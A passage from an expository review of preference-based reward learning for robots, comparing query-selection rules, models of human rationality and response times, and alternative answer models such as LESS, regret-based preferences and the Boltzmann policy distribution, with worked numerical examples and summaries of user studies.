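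All of this assumes that people say "About Equal" when the formula predicts they will. Some might say it whenever a pair takes effort to compare, even if the choice is between a collision and leaving the road. The 2019 user studies didn't test this assumption, because they used only forced choices.

Even easy questions take time, so Bıyık and colleagues also gave the robot a rule for when to stop. The designer assigns each question a cost, in the same units as information. The robot picks the question with the largest information gain minus cost, and stops when that difference is negative.

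They argued that stopping at this point is optimal. Because of diminishing returns, a series of further questions can't give the robot more information than the sum of what each would give if the robot asked it now. No single question would now give enough information to justify asking it, so the whole series wouldn't either.

But this argument fixes the later questions in advance, so it has the same problem as the guarantee. Suppose a question has a cost of 0.85 bits and yields 0.81 bits of information. If its answer shows which of two follow-up questions will yield a full bit, asking the first question and then that follow-up yields more information than their total cost, even if neither follow-up was worth asking at the start. The rule can therefore stop too early in principle, but in simulations it stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

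Choosing the cost is harder than applying the rule. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 people, found the cost that would have stopped each session once learning had levelled off, and used the average of those costs for another 100 simulated people. They didn't base the cost on how long real people take to answer or how tired they get.

One of the cost functions they tested favors questions in which the clips differ much more in one feature than in any other. Such questions may be easier to understand, because a driver comparing two clips that differ only in distance from the other car knows what the question is about. But a robot that asked only such questions would get little direct evidence of how much speed she would give up for more distance, since she would never have to choose between them.

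### What simulated and real people did

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four tasks: the driving and tossing tasks, a robot arm reaching past an obstacle, and an artificial linear system. They simulated 100 people with random weights for each task. The robot learned faster with information gain in all four, whether or not "About Equal" was an allowed answer. It also did so in the three tasks where they repeated the test using continuous optimization instead of a fixed pool of questions.

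The simulated people gave fewer wrong answers when the robot chose questions by information gain than by volume removal, especially early on, when it has the least evidence to offset a mistake. They gave only slightly fewer than when it chose questions at random, so information gain made questions easier mainly by avoiding the hard ones that volume removal selects. Its main advantage over random questions is that the robot learns more from each answer.

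The simulated people answered by the same logistic formula that the robot used to judge which questions were easy. The simulations therefore confirm that the rule works when the formula correctly describes how people answer. Real participants were needed to test whether people find the questions the robot judged easy to be easy in practice.

Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing studies, and 12 in a study with a physical robot arm. In each task, participants answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain, without knowing which method had chosen each question. After each question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose, and said whether they could tell the clips apart.

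Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced significantly more pairs they couldn't tell apart in the driving task (p < 0.05) and the tossing task (p < 0.005), but not with the physical arm. At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, each participant saw two new movements, one optimized for the weights the robot had learned through each rule. On average, participants significantly preferred the movement from information gain in both tasks (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this step for the arm because optimizing its movement would have taken too long.

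People preferred the driving the robot learned from fifteen questions chosen by information gain to the driving it learned from fifteen chosen by volume removal. This final preference is the most useful result because it concerns what the robot learned and not only how the session felt.

The ease ratings are harder to interpret. People would find a question easier if the clips were visibly different, so removing the indistinguishable pairs could explain much of the gap. The ratings don't show that information gain distinguishes fairly hard questions from very hard ones. They also measure how easy a choice felt, and a person can feel sure of an answer that doesn't match her preferences. Bıyık and colleagues couldn't count wrong answers from real people, since nobody knew those people's true weights.

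Their 2020 paper describes an earlier study in which 15 people trained a robot arm with one demonstration and 15 volume-removal questions. People preferred the resulting robot to one trained on five demonstrations, but they didn't find the training significantly easier. One participant couldn't tell what the questions were meant to find out and wanted the system to explain, for example, which movement avoided a collision better. Choosing questions by information gain doesn't provide such an explanation. In their list of limitations, Bıyık and colleagues cite later research suggesting that even the easy questions this method chooses can give people the wrong idea of what the robot has already learned.

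### Telling people what to look at

In 2026, Merker and colleagues combined information gain with the kind of explanation that the participant had asked for. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, which can mislead it about anything the teacher wasn't paying attention to. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee might focus on keeping the cup upright and forget to keep it away from people. More demonstrations don't always help. In the 2020 simulations of a robot arm, starting from three demonstrations gave worse results than starting from one, because poor demonstrations made the robot confident in the wrong weights.

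Merker and colleagues use a diagnosis from their earlier work to sort the features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they taught poorly, and those irrelevant to the task. They then rebuild the starting belief so that the robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the weights on irrelevant features are close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty now concerns the poorly taught features, so choosing questions by information gain automatically leads the robot to ask about them.

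The robot also names those features and asks the person to focus on them when comparing the clips. Its answer model now gives each feature its own rationality coefficient, which is zero for every feature the person is supposed to ignore. The model thus assumes that people notice only the differences the robot has pointed out, and the instruction is meant to make that assumption true.

In simulations with two kitchen and desk scenes, the rebuilt belief helped most when the robot had asked only a few questions. Merker and colleagues measured the true reward of the trajectories that the learned weights ranked highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of poorly taught features, the result was 13.0% better after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten, than with information gain and an ordinary belief from the same demonstrations. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one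 combination, but the averages are a better guide to what a designer could expect.

The instruction could also hurt the robot's performance. When the demonstrations had taught one feature poorly, the simulated robot that directed attention improved quickly, then got worse as it asked more questions. When Merker and colleagues added the instruction to a robot with the ordinary belief, its performance levelled off at a lower level than without the instruction in every setting.

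This happens because directing a person's attention to one feature hides how she trades it off against others. If the robot asks the brisk driver, whose weights are (0.8, 0.6), to consider only distance, she will pick the clip with more distance. Someone with weights of (0.1, 0.6) will do the same, and just as reliably, so her answers don't show how she would balance distance against speed. As they accumulate, the robot's estimate of the distance weight grows. Because the weight vector can't be longer than 1, the estimated weight on speed has to shrink, even though she has given no sign that she cares less about speed.

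Merker and colleagues then tested both ideas on 12 people. The participants answered ten questions about each of two coffee-carrying tasks under four conditions: with both the rebuilt belief and the instruction, with either one alone, and with neither. The researchers told the participants what the robot should aim for and showed them three good trajectories. They could therefore check what the robot had learned against a known reward function, which the 2019 studies lacked.

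The table gives the main results. F is the ratio of the variation that a change produced to the remaining variation, so a larger F means a clearer effect.

| Outcome | What changed | F(1, 11) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the learned reward | Rebuilt belief | 126.68 | < 0.001 |
| Quality of the learned reward | Instruction | 71.92 | < 0.001 |
| Quality of the learned reward | Extra benefit from using both | 15.33 | 0.002 |
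| Ease of answering | Instruction | 15.31 | 0.002 |
| Understanding a question's purpose | Instruction | 6.66 | 0.026 |
| Ability to express what the robot needs to learn | Instruction | 2.96 | 0.113 |

The instruction also significantly reduced the workload people reported, but their rankings showed no significant difference between the four conditions. Some liked being told what to look at. Two participants described the trade-off problem. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features personally.

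Twelve people are enough to detect effects this large. But the robot in this study had the correct list of poorly taught features, whereas in practice it would have to work out the list and sometimes get it wrong. Each task also ended after ten questions, so the study can't show whether people's results would eventually decline as the simulated ones did. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot becomes surer about the features it has asked about. They haven't tested when to widen it, or whether people would find the changing instructions confusing.

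The participants were also working towards assigned goals. Telling a person to concentrate on distance makes her answers about distance more reliable, but it could also make distance seem more important to her. A study with assigned goals can't detect that change. The same concern applies to any labelling aid that makes people's answers more consistent by steering what they notice.

### Ease according to the same model

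Information gain uses the logistic formula to estimate how hard a question is. A question counts as easy if the reward gap would be large for most of the weights the robot considers plausible. People may find a question hard for reasons unrelated to the gap.

In the φ = (1, −2) query, the driver who watches only her own car sees the small difference in speed but misses the large difference in distance. The tailgater's chance of picking A drops from 90% to 65%, and the dawdler's rises from 10% to 35%. The robot calculates that this question will yield 0.36 bits, but even a robot that accounted for her habit would get only about 0.07. In the φ = (2, 1) query, she can see the large difference in speed. That question would yield about 0.23 bits, although the robot calculates 0.14. Choosing by information gain therefore makes the robot ask her the less informative of the two questions and then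 treat her answer as stronger evidence than it is.

Choosing questions by information gain also tends to produce pairs of clips that differ greatly, because large differences usually increase the reward gap. The robot may therefore ask about the trade-offs between speed and safety that people find hard even when the gap is large.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledged that their approach is limited by how accurately it models the person, and proposed learning a separate model for each user. Their appendix describes a first step, in which the robot estimates δ and a rationality coefficient along with the weights.

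## The view that each person's reliability must be estimated

Even an easy question can go to a careless person. Some researchers therefore keep the logistic formula but object to fixing its noise level in advance. They put the rationality coefficient β back into the answer model:

p(I | w, β) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I · β · (w · φ)))

At β = 0, the person answers at random. As β grows, she picks the better clip more reliably, and in the limit she never makes a mistake. Setting β to 1 gives the 2017 formula.

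### How much one answer should count

Suppose the robot again starts by treating the brisk driver, the tailgater and the dawdler as equally likely, and the person answers A to the φ = (1, −2) query. The robot's new belief depends heavily on the β it assumes.

| Assumed β | Brisk driver | Tailgater | Dawdler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.000015 |

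If the person is a tailgater who answers carefully, with a true β of 5, a robot that assumes 0.5 underestimates her reliability. It needs five such answers to become as sure of her weights as it should have been after one. The extra questions waste her time, but the robot's belief still moves in the right direction.

Overestimating a careless person's reliability is worse. A dawdler with a true β of 0.5 picks A by mistake one time in four. If the robot assumes a β of 5, a single mistake cuts the probability of her true weights to about one in 67,000. Suppose it asks the question four times and she gives three Bs and one A, which is typical for her. The robot then puts the probability that she is a dawdler at 55% if it assumes the correct β, 46% if it assumes 1, and 0.02% if it assumes 5. In the last case it is 99.98% sure that she is the brisk driver, the only candidate who might plausibly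 give both answers at that β.

Underrating a person's reliability can also mislead the robot if it keeps asking the same question. A careful brisk driver with a β of 5 picks B on this question 88% of the time. A robot that assumes a β of 0.5 predicts B 55% of the time from a brisk driver and 75% of the time from a dawdler, so after nine Bs and one A it puts the probability that she is a dawdler at 90%. Asking other questions usually corrects this. For example, she nearly always picks A on the φ = (2, 1) query, which fits a brisk driver much better.

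### Separating β from the weights

The robot can learn only the product of β and w from comparisons, so it needs a further restriction to learn each separately. The simplest is to fix the length of w at 1. The direction of w then describes what the person wants, and β describes how consistently her answers follow it. If she has the tailgater's weights and picks A on the φ = (1, −2) query 90% of the time, her β is 1. If she picks it 99% of the time, her β is about 2.1.

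This is a convention, so someone who cares a great deal and answers carelessly gets the same β as someone who cares little and answers carefully. A robot planning one person's drive can ignore the difference, because both people rank the trajectories in the same order, but the difference matters when a robot has to weigh one passenger's wishes against another's.

Fixing the length may also not be enough in a short session. If some set of weights fits every answer, as will often happen with ten answers, a higher β always makes those answers more probable, so the data place no upper limit on β. The robot then needs either a starting belief about β or some questions whose options are close enough for the person to answer wrongly.

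Calibration questions are another solution. The researcher tells the person which reward to aim for, which makes the reward gaps known and leaves β as the only unknown. If every question has the same gap g, the best-fitting value is

β = ln(right answers / wrong answers) / g

With 20 questions and a gap of 2, 17 right answers give a β of 0.87, 19 give 1.47, and 20 give an infinite β. Estimates from small samples can therefore be misleading. The method also assumes that people are as reliable about an assigned goal as about their own wishes, which is not obvious.

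### What fitting β gains

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether estimating a person's reliability, β, is worth the effort. The researchers noted that using one fixed β for every kind of feedback ignores how much harder it can be to steer a robot by hand than to compare two clips.

The simulated robot moved around a grid of 100 coloured squares, with a separate reward for each of four colours. These four rewards formed a vector with a fixed length of 1. Simulated people gave one of three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, or emergency stops, in which the person chooses when to halt the robot. Each person first gave 20 pieces of calibration feedback, five for each of four known reward vectors. The robot then had to learn an unknown reward vector from five more pieces of feedback.

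The researchers compared a robot that used the fitted β with one that assumed a β of 1 and one that had the true value. They measured regret, here the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the robot missed. When people were very noisy, the fitted robot did much better than the one that assumed 1, and about as well as the one with the true value. When people were more reliable than a β of 1 implies, assuming 1 added little regret but led to larger errors in the estimated reward values.

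Ghosal and colleagues explained the asymmetry with three propositions. Two are sound. A higher assumed β makes the robot more confident, and it makes the true reward exponentially less likely after the person makes a mistake. Under the other, if the person never errs, her true reward is a best fit to her answer whatever β the robot assumes, but the proof doesn't establish this. A brisk driver who never errs picks B on the φ = (1, −2) query, yet at any finite β above zero, the dawdler's weights make that answer more probable than her own weights do. The simulations are a safer basis for Ghosal and colleagues' advice to guess low when β is uncertain.

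Guessing low causes another problem when the robot also chooses which kind of feedback to request. In the grid world, the robot learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations if people were noisy, and more from demonstrations if they were reliable, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A noisy demonstrator, choosing among a great many options, often picks an uninformative one, whereas a comparison can leave such options out. In one test, the simulated people were excellent at comparisons (β = 10) and terrible at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for all feedback requested the wrong kind, and using the correct values to make this choice made a large difference.

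Seven people then took part in a study, each giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers fitted β on four rewards and used it to learn the fifth. Fitting β helped the robot learn from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when it chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference with comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly.

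The comparisons behind that last result, which seems most relevant to the 2017 method, were unusually easy. The screen showed the reward for each colour and how many steps each path spent on it, so participants could calculate the answer. The demonstrations were deliberately hard, with slippery controls and six time steps a second. The study shows that reliability can differ greatly between tasks, but it provides little evidence about how reliably people compare driving clips.

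### Why a less reliable person can be more informative

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that when several people share the same preferences and differ only in β, asking the most reliable one is often a mistake.

Suppose the robot is already sure that A is better than B, but not whether the reward gap is 1 or 3. Someone with a β of 4 picks A 98% of the time if the gap is 1 and practically always if it is 3. Someone with a β of 1 picks A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% if it is 3. If the two gaps are equally likely, an answer from the less reliable person gives about 0.07 bits of information about the gap, compared with 0.01 bits from the more reliable person. The less reliable person's answer is more informative because her error rate varies more with the size of the gap, while the choices of someone who never errs would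 show only which option is better.

The size of each effect matters because the robot has to make trade-offs, and the signs alone don't determine whether a gain in speed justifies a loss of distance.

Barnett and colleagues built a robot learner that, before each question, calculates which person's answer should leave its belief closest to the true weights. They tested it on simulated restaurant recommendations, where the reward depended on cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness. They simulated 21 people, with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and did 100 runs of 100 random questions each. Choosing the person this way beat always asking the most reliable one, asking someone at random, and always asking the person with a β of 1. The learner tended to choose people with a high β at first, while it was still learning which options were better, and people with a lower β later, when it was estimating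 how much better they were.

They also proved that the belief converges on the true weights after enough random questions, as long as every β is positive and finite. If a β is zero, the answers give no information about the weights, and if it is infinite, they don't show how large the weights are.

They rejected volume removal for choosing whom to ask, arguing that a higher β removes more volume without necessarily improving the belief. That is true of the substitute function in the 2017 update. The logistic formula has the opposite problem, because it gives the highest possible score to someone who answers at random, just as it does to a pair of identical clips.

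A robot that can design its own questions has less need to ask unreliable people. The formula multiplies β by φ, so halving the difference between two clips has the same effect as halving the person's β. The robot could therefore show a careful person two clips that differ less. Barnett and colleagues drew their questions at random to isolate the choice of person, so their setup did not allow this alternative.

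The result also depends on knowing each person's β beforehand. If someone picks A 73% of the time, she may be fairly reliable and facing a small gap in reward between A and B, or careless and facing a large one. The robot can use her mistakes to measure the gap only if it already knows how reliable she is.

### Response times

The time a person takes to answer might distinguish these two cases. Psychologists often describe a choice as a random walk, in which evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the reward gap and the person answers when it reaches a threshold a in either direction. A more cautious person has a higher threshold. In this model, the chance that a person picks the better option follows the logistic formula exactly, with β equal to 2a, and the average decision time is a · tanh(a · gap) / gap.

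A hasty person with a threshold of 1 who faces a gap of 1 picks the better option 88% of the time, and so does a cautious person with a threshold of 2 who faces a gap of 0.5. Their choices look the same, but the cautious person takes four times as long.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, showed that choices alone identify the weights multiplied by 2a, while choices and times together identify the weights divided by a. Dividing one estimate by the other isolates a. However, this separation also depends on a convention, because the model assumes that everyone's evidence has the same amount of random noise.

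Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. If a person picks the same option on nearly every question, her choices don't show whether her preference is moderate or overwhelming, but the speed of her answers can. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) proved that the error in the estimated weights grows exponentially with the size of the true weights when only choices are used, but much more slowly when response times are included. They simulated their experiments' response times with the same random-walk model, so the experiments can't show whether real people's times follow it.

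The evidence from real response times is mixed. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used data from 42 people who had chosen between pairs of foods. They trained a language model on data from most of the participants and had it predict the choices of a group it had not seen, given 16 example answers. Adding response times raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%.

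Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, made the weaker assumption that a quick answer indicates a stronger preference than a slow answer from the same person. This avoids mistaking a fast reader for someone with strong opinions. With simulated response times, their method needed only 61–83% of the data to match the standard one. But real response times from 227 crowdworkers comparing texts were not a useful signal. The workers also filled in ratings and justifications, which may have obscured how long the choice itself took.

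The same workers had said whether each preference was slight or clear. Using these statements improved the results on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement between workers improved them by 3.0 points, but a robot with one user has no other people's answers to compare.

None of these researchers timed people comparing robot movements, where response times are harder to interpret. A person has to watch both clips and may not be able to decide until the clips start to differ. A driver torn between a collision and leaving the road would also answer slowly, and under the random-walk model, her hesitation would imply a small reward gap.

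### When the errors lean one way

Changing β makes the answer curve steeper or flatter, but for any β of zero or more, the model predicts that the person picks the better clip at least half the time. A real person can do worse. Suppose the driver who watches only her own car has the brisk driver's weights. On the φ = (1, −2) query, she sees the gain in speed but not the loss of distance, so she picks A 69% of the time, although B is the better clip by her own standards.

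If the researcher calibrated her on equal numbers of φ = (1, −2) and φ = (2, 1) questions, the best-fitting β would be about 0.59. That value would not show that she gets one type of question mostly wrong and the other mostly right. Her answers would still match those of someone who doesn't care about distance, and with enough of them the robot would infer that she doesn't.

Defenders of fitting reply that the lower β limits the damage. After ten answers the belief is still wide enough to include weights that value distance, so the robot has some reason to stay clear of other cars. Ghosal and colleagues tested this reply on simulated people with three biases that the robot did not know about. Myopic people undervalued later rewards, people with an extremal bias judged an experience by its most intense moments, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

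When the robot learned from demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for the myopic and extremal biases. When people had both biases at once, regret was 0.37 with a β of 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for a robot with a correct model of the biases. For myopic people, setting the default robot's β to 0.5 brought its performance closer to that of the robot with a fitted β, and setting it to 5 made its performance worse. Much of the benefit of fitting therefore came from treating people as less reliable. When the robot learned from comparisons, fitting β helped if people were moderately myopic, but if they were severely myopic, even a robot with a correct model of the bias performed poorly.

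Fitting β did not help when the person was optimistic. The best β for an optimist varied from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on the calibration rewards didn't carry over to others. Strong optimism also made every candidate reward fit the person's behaviour about equally badly. The researchers warned against treating all human behaviour as noisily rational, particularly where safety is at stake.

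In May 2026 Horter and colleagues proposed giving every answer its own β. A language model acting as judge reads the question and the person's answer, and estimates the probability D that the answer reflects a cognitive bias. The program then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

In their larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so β drops sharply as D passes θ. It is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5.

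They tested it on multiple-choice questions that psychologists and others had designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, where people stick too closely to the first figure or diagnosis they are given. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on these preferences, and used it to fine-tune a language model. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model gave the unbiased answer.

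| Training | Larger set (about 29,000 cases) | Smaller set (205 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β, from 0.1 to 1 | about 1.7% | about 9–10% |
| Separate β for each answer | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Before any of this training, the model scored 42.4% on the larger set. Every fixed β failed, which supports the objection to using a single number for everyone. If three-quarters of the answers favor the same side, trusting all of them less doesn't change which side has the majority.

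The judge has to assess the answer as well as the question. When Horter and colleagues based β on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, accuracy on the smaller set fell back to 9.4%, because the program discounted the answers of people who had avoided the bias along with those of people who had shown it.

So β is no longer part of an ordinary answer model. Suppose A is better by 2, and the judge would give a D of 0.3 to a choice of A and 0.5 to a choice of B. The formula's probabilities for the two answers then add up to about 1.35, not 1. They can still be used to weight answers already received, but a robot would have to rescale them before calculating information gain.

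The gains also depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. The share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy. Horter and colleagues acknowledged that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but argued that they let it do so only where decades of experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

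That defence is harder to make for driving. The test questions had right answers, which the judge could often recognise, but no right answer exists for whether a given passenger should want to overtake. Because β stays between 0 and 1 in this scheme, the program can ignore an answer but cannot reverse it. It learned the unbiased answers from the quarter of the labels that favoured them. If every passenger overlooked the other car in every clip, even a perfect judge would leave the robot with almost nothing to learn from, because there would be so few reliable answers.

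## The view that people err in patterns a noise term cannot capture

Lowering β is a sensible response to random slips, but some researchers think that many human errors follow patterns. If they do, the answer model has the wrong form, and no value of β will fix it.

Suppose a person with the dawdler's weights, (−0.6, 0.8), watches clips from a camera that travels with the car and keeps it in the middle of the screen, so she can't tell that the car goes faster in one clip than in the other. In the φ = (2, 1) query, the car in A goes faster and keeps more distance. Under her weights, the extra distance doesn't quite make up for the extra speed, so she should pick A only 40% of the time. But she sees only the difference in distance, so she picks A 69% of the time.

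In the robot's model, the tailgater chooses A 60% of the time and the dawdler 40%. Each A therefore multiplies the odds that she is the tailgater by about 1.5, and each B divides them by the same number. After ten questions with seven As, the odds are five to one. After a hundred questions with 69 As, they are about four million to one. With a β of 0.5, the odds grow more slowly but still reach about 2,000 to one.

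Random slips do much less harm. If she could see the speeds but carelessly picked A 45% of the time instead of 40%, a hundred answers would still favour the dawdler by about 55 to one.

Asking different questions wouldn't expose the camera problem, because all her answers fit someone who doesn't care about speed, with weights of (0, 0.8).

The proposed replacements for the answer model start from different claims about what people do. Anca Dragan, who co-developed the 2017 method, also helped develop two of them.

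### Counting near-duplicates once

The Boltzmann model extends the logistic formula to any number of options and shares the near-duplicate problem of Luce's axiom. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argued that the problem is much worse for robots, because movements form a continuum and nearly every trajectory has similar neighbours.

In their example, a person can reach a goal by walking left or right around an obstacle, and both routes are equally good. If the designer adds two near-copies of the right-hand route, the Boltzmann probability of going left falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

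Their alternative, LESS, divides each option's share by the number of options like it:

p(ξ) is proportional to exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

The sum runs over all the options ξ′, including ξ itself. The similarity s is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls along a bell-shaped curve as their features differ more. In the example, the left route resembles only itself, so its sum is 1. Each route on the right resembles all three on that side, so its sum is about 3. The three together then count as one option, and the probability of going left returns to 0.5.

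To test this, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group chose among a good route on the left, a good route on the right, and a poor route through the obstacle, and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, had two more routes on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In fact, 41% did, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4).

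A sample of 37 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, so the result is clearer evidence against the Boltzmann model than for LESS. People also preferred one of the three right-hand routes to the other two, which neither model predicted.

The flaw doesn't affect an ordinary comparison of two clips. Clip A's sum is its similarity to itself plus its similarity to B, and clip B's sum is its similarity to itself plus its similarity to A. Similarity is the same in both directions, so the sums are equal and cancel, and LESS gives exactly the 2017 formula. The flaw matters when a question shows three or more clips, and most of all when the robot learns from demonstrations, as in the method of Palan and colleagues, because a demonstration is a choice among all the movements the person could have made.

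A robot using the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible movements and too much from one that resembles few. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and compared each demonstration with different random samples of alternative movements. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the robot's conclusions were more consistent across samples with LESS than with the Boltzmann model if the samples contained up to 100 movements. With 300 or more, there was no significant difference. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the conclusions were less consistent with LESS than with the Boltzmann model.

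### Judging a clip by where it leads

A second objection does affect comparisons of two clips. The 2017 formula scores a clip by the reward collected during it, called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people also consider where each clip starts and ends.

They describe two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and is about to crash badly, but the clip ends before the impact. In the other, the car escapes the same kind of crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so it has the lower partial return, but most people would presumably still prefer it.

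Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let V(s) be the most reward that anyone could collect from state s onwards. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip with partial return R(ξ), and the choice probability based on it, are:

regret(ξ) = V(start) − (R(ξ) + V(end))

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

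A clip in which every action is the best possible has a regret of zero. When luck plays a part, the regret of each step is the best expected total reward from that state minus the expected total reward after the action the person took. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision, so it has positive regret.

In the 2017 method both clips start from the same state, so V(start) cancels and the regret model replaces the reward gap w · φ with w · φ + V(end of A) − V(end of B). Suppose A is better than B by 0.4 during the clip but leaves the car stuck behind a lorry, so the best continuation is worth 2 less than B's. The 2017 formula predicts that the person picks A 60% of the time, while the regret model predicts 17%. With clips of only five time steps, much of what a driver cares about may happen after the clip ends. If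 both clips run until the task is finished, no further reward remains after either one, so the two models agree.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better, using a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and paid a small amount for each move. Online workers learned the game and practised driving the van, then compared pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

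| Model | Average loss (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is the exponential of minus the loss. The regret model fits better, but neither model comes close to predicting individual answers. A more direct test used pairs of paths with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the path that ended in a better position relative to its start (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), so partial return leaves out something that influences their choices.

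The researchers also divided the answers into small sets and learned a reward function from each. With about 36 or 90 answers, the regret model led to significantly better driving of the van. With 18 the difference wasn't significant, and with 180 or more both models led to nearly the best possible driving. The regret model thus did better with about as many answers as one person might give a robot.

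Part of the advantage comes from a problem that need not arise in the 2017 method. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference between their partial returns, so the answers can't reveal that constant. In the delivery game, each move costs a dollar, so the van should hurry to its destination, but if each move earned a dollar, it should drive around forever. Knox and colleagues had to collect a second batch of specially chosen pairs to help the partial return model, which otherwise did worse than random driving. A car that always plans the same number of steps ahead would behave the same whatever the constant was.

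The regret model assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which a novice might not. The program must also solve a planning problem to work out V for each set of weights it considers. Knox and colleagues used an approximation, but found that learning was still slower and less stable. The drawbacks would be greater for the 2017 method, because V is the highest of many weighted sums, one for each way of carrying on from the end of the clip. The belief might therefore no longer have a single peak, and the random walk could miss part of it.

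### Mistaking regret for reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation for why methods based on partial return work as often as they do, even if people answer by regret.

A program that assumes partial return fits a number to each step so that the totals predict people's answers. If the answers follow regret, the number for each step is minus that step's regret, which researchers call the optimal advantage. This number is zero for the best action in any state and negative for every other action. A robot that treats these numbers as rewards and maximizes their total will therefore take the best action every time. It may even learn faster, because each number shows immediately whether an action was right.

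In practice the program learns the numbers only approximately. If a small error makes some loop of actions add up to more than zero, the robot can collect unlimited reward by repeating that loop and will never finish its task. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the robot will finish as soon as it can, even when continuing would be better. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds with simulated people, treating the numbers as rewards changed the result in 75, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted the direction of the change in 73 of those.

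Knox and colleagues concluded that the mistake isn't ruinous on average, but warned that this was no reason to ignore it. The result is also less reassuring for a robot that learns in one situation and acts in another, because the regret of an action depends on what lies ahead. Pulling out to overtake is a good decision when the road is clear and a mistake when a lorry is coming, though the speed and the drift from the lane centre may be the same in both cases. Weights that reflect regret in one set of traffic scenarios may therefore be wrong for another.

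### Habits that last

A third proposal addresses mistakes that people repeat. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) begin with the example of a commuter who has three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A on each of the first four days. Anyone who had watched the commuter would predict A for day five, but the Boltzmann model still predicts B because it treats the four earlier choices as independent mistakes.

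Their model assumes that people choose a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, and then keep to it. The probability of a policy π is

p(π) is proportional to exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that a person following the policy can expect. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, as before, but now one choice is evidence about the next. Suppose the possible policies are to take A, B or C every day, with starting probabilities of 10%, 85% and 5%. If choices were separate accidents, four As in a row would have a probability of one in 10,000, and the chance of A on day five would still be 10%. If the person is following a policy, the first day settles the question. The full model also includes policies that mix the routes, so it adapts more gradually.

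Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a program trained to imitate a large set of human recordings, although it adapted to each person using only the few minutes of play so far. Artificial teammates trained with the policy model also performed better than those trained with the Boltzmann model, but their partner in that test was a program imitating people.

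This is strong evidence that people's departures from the best behaviour persist. But the study tested prediction with a robot that already knew the players wanted to deliver soup. We can conclude that someone who keeps taking the long route is following a habit only if we know that she wants the shortest one. A robot that doesn't know her reward function could equally conclude that she likes the scenery on the long route.

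The same ambiguity arises in the camera example. A robot with a policy model could learn that this person always answers as if speed made no difference, and so predict her next answer well. It still couldn't tell whether she doesn't care about speed or can't see it. Laidlaw and Dragan expected that a better model of behaviour would improve reward learning, but they left that for later work.

### Models that fit the person, the setting and the moment

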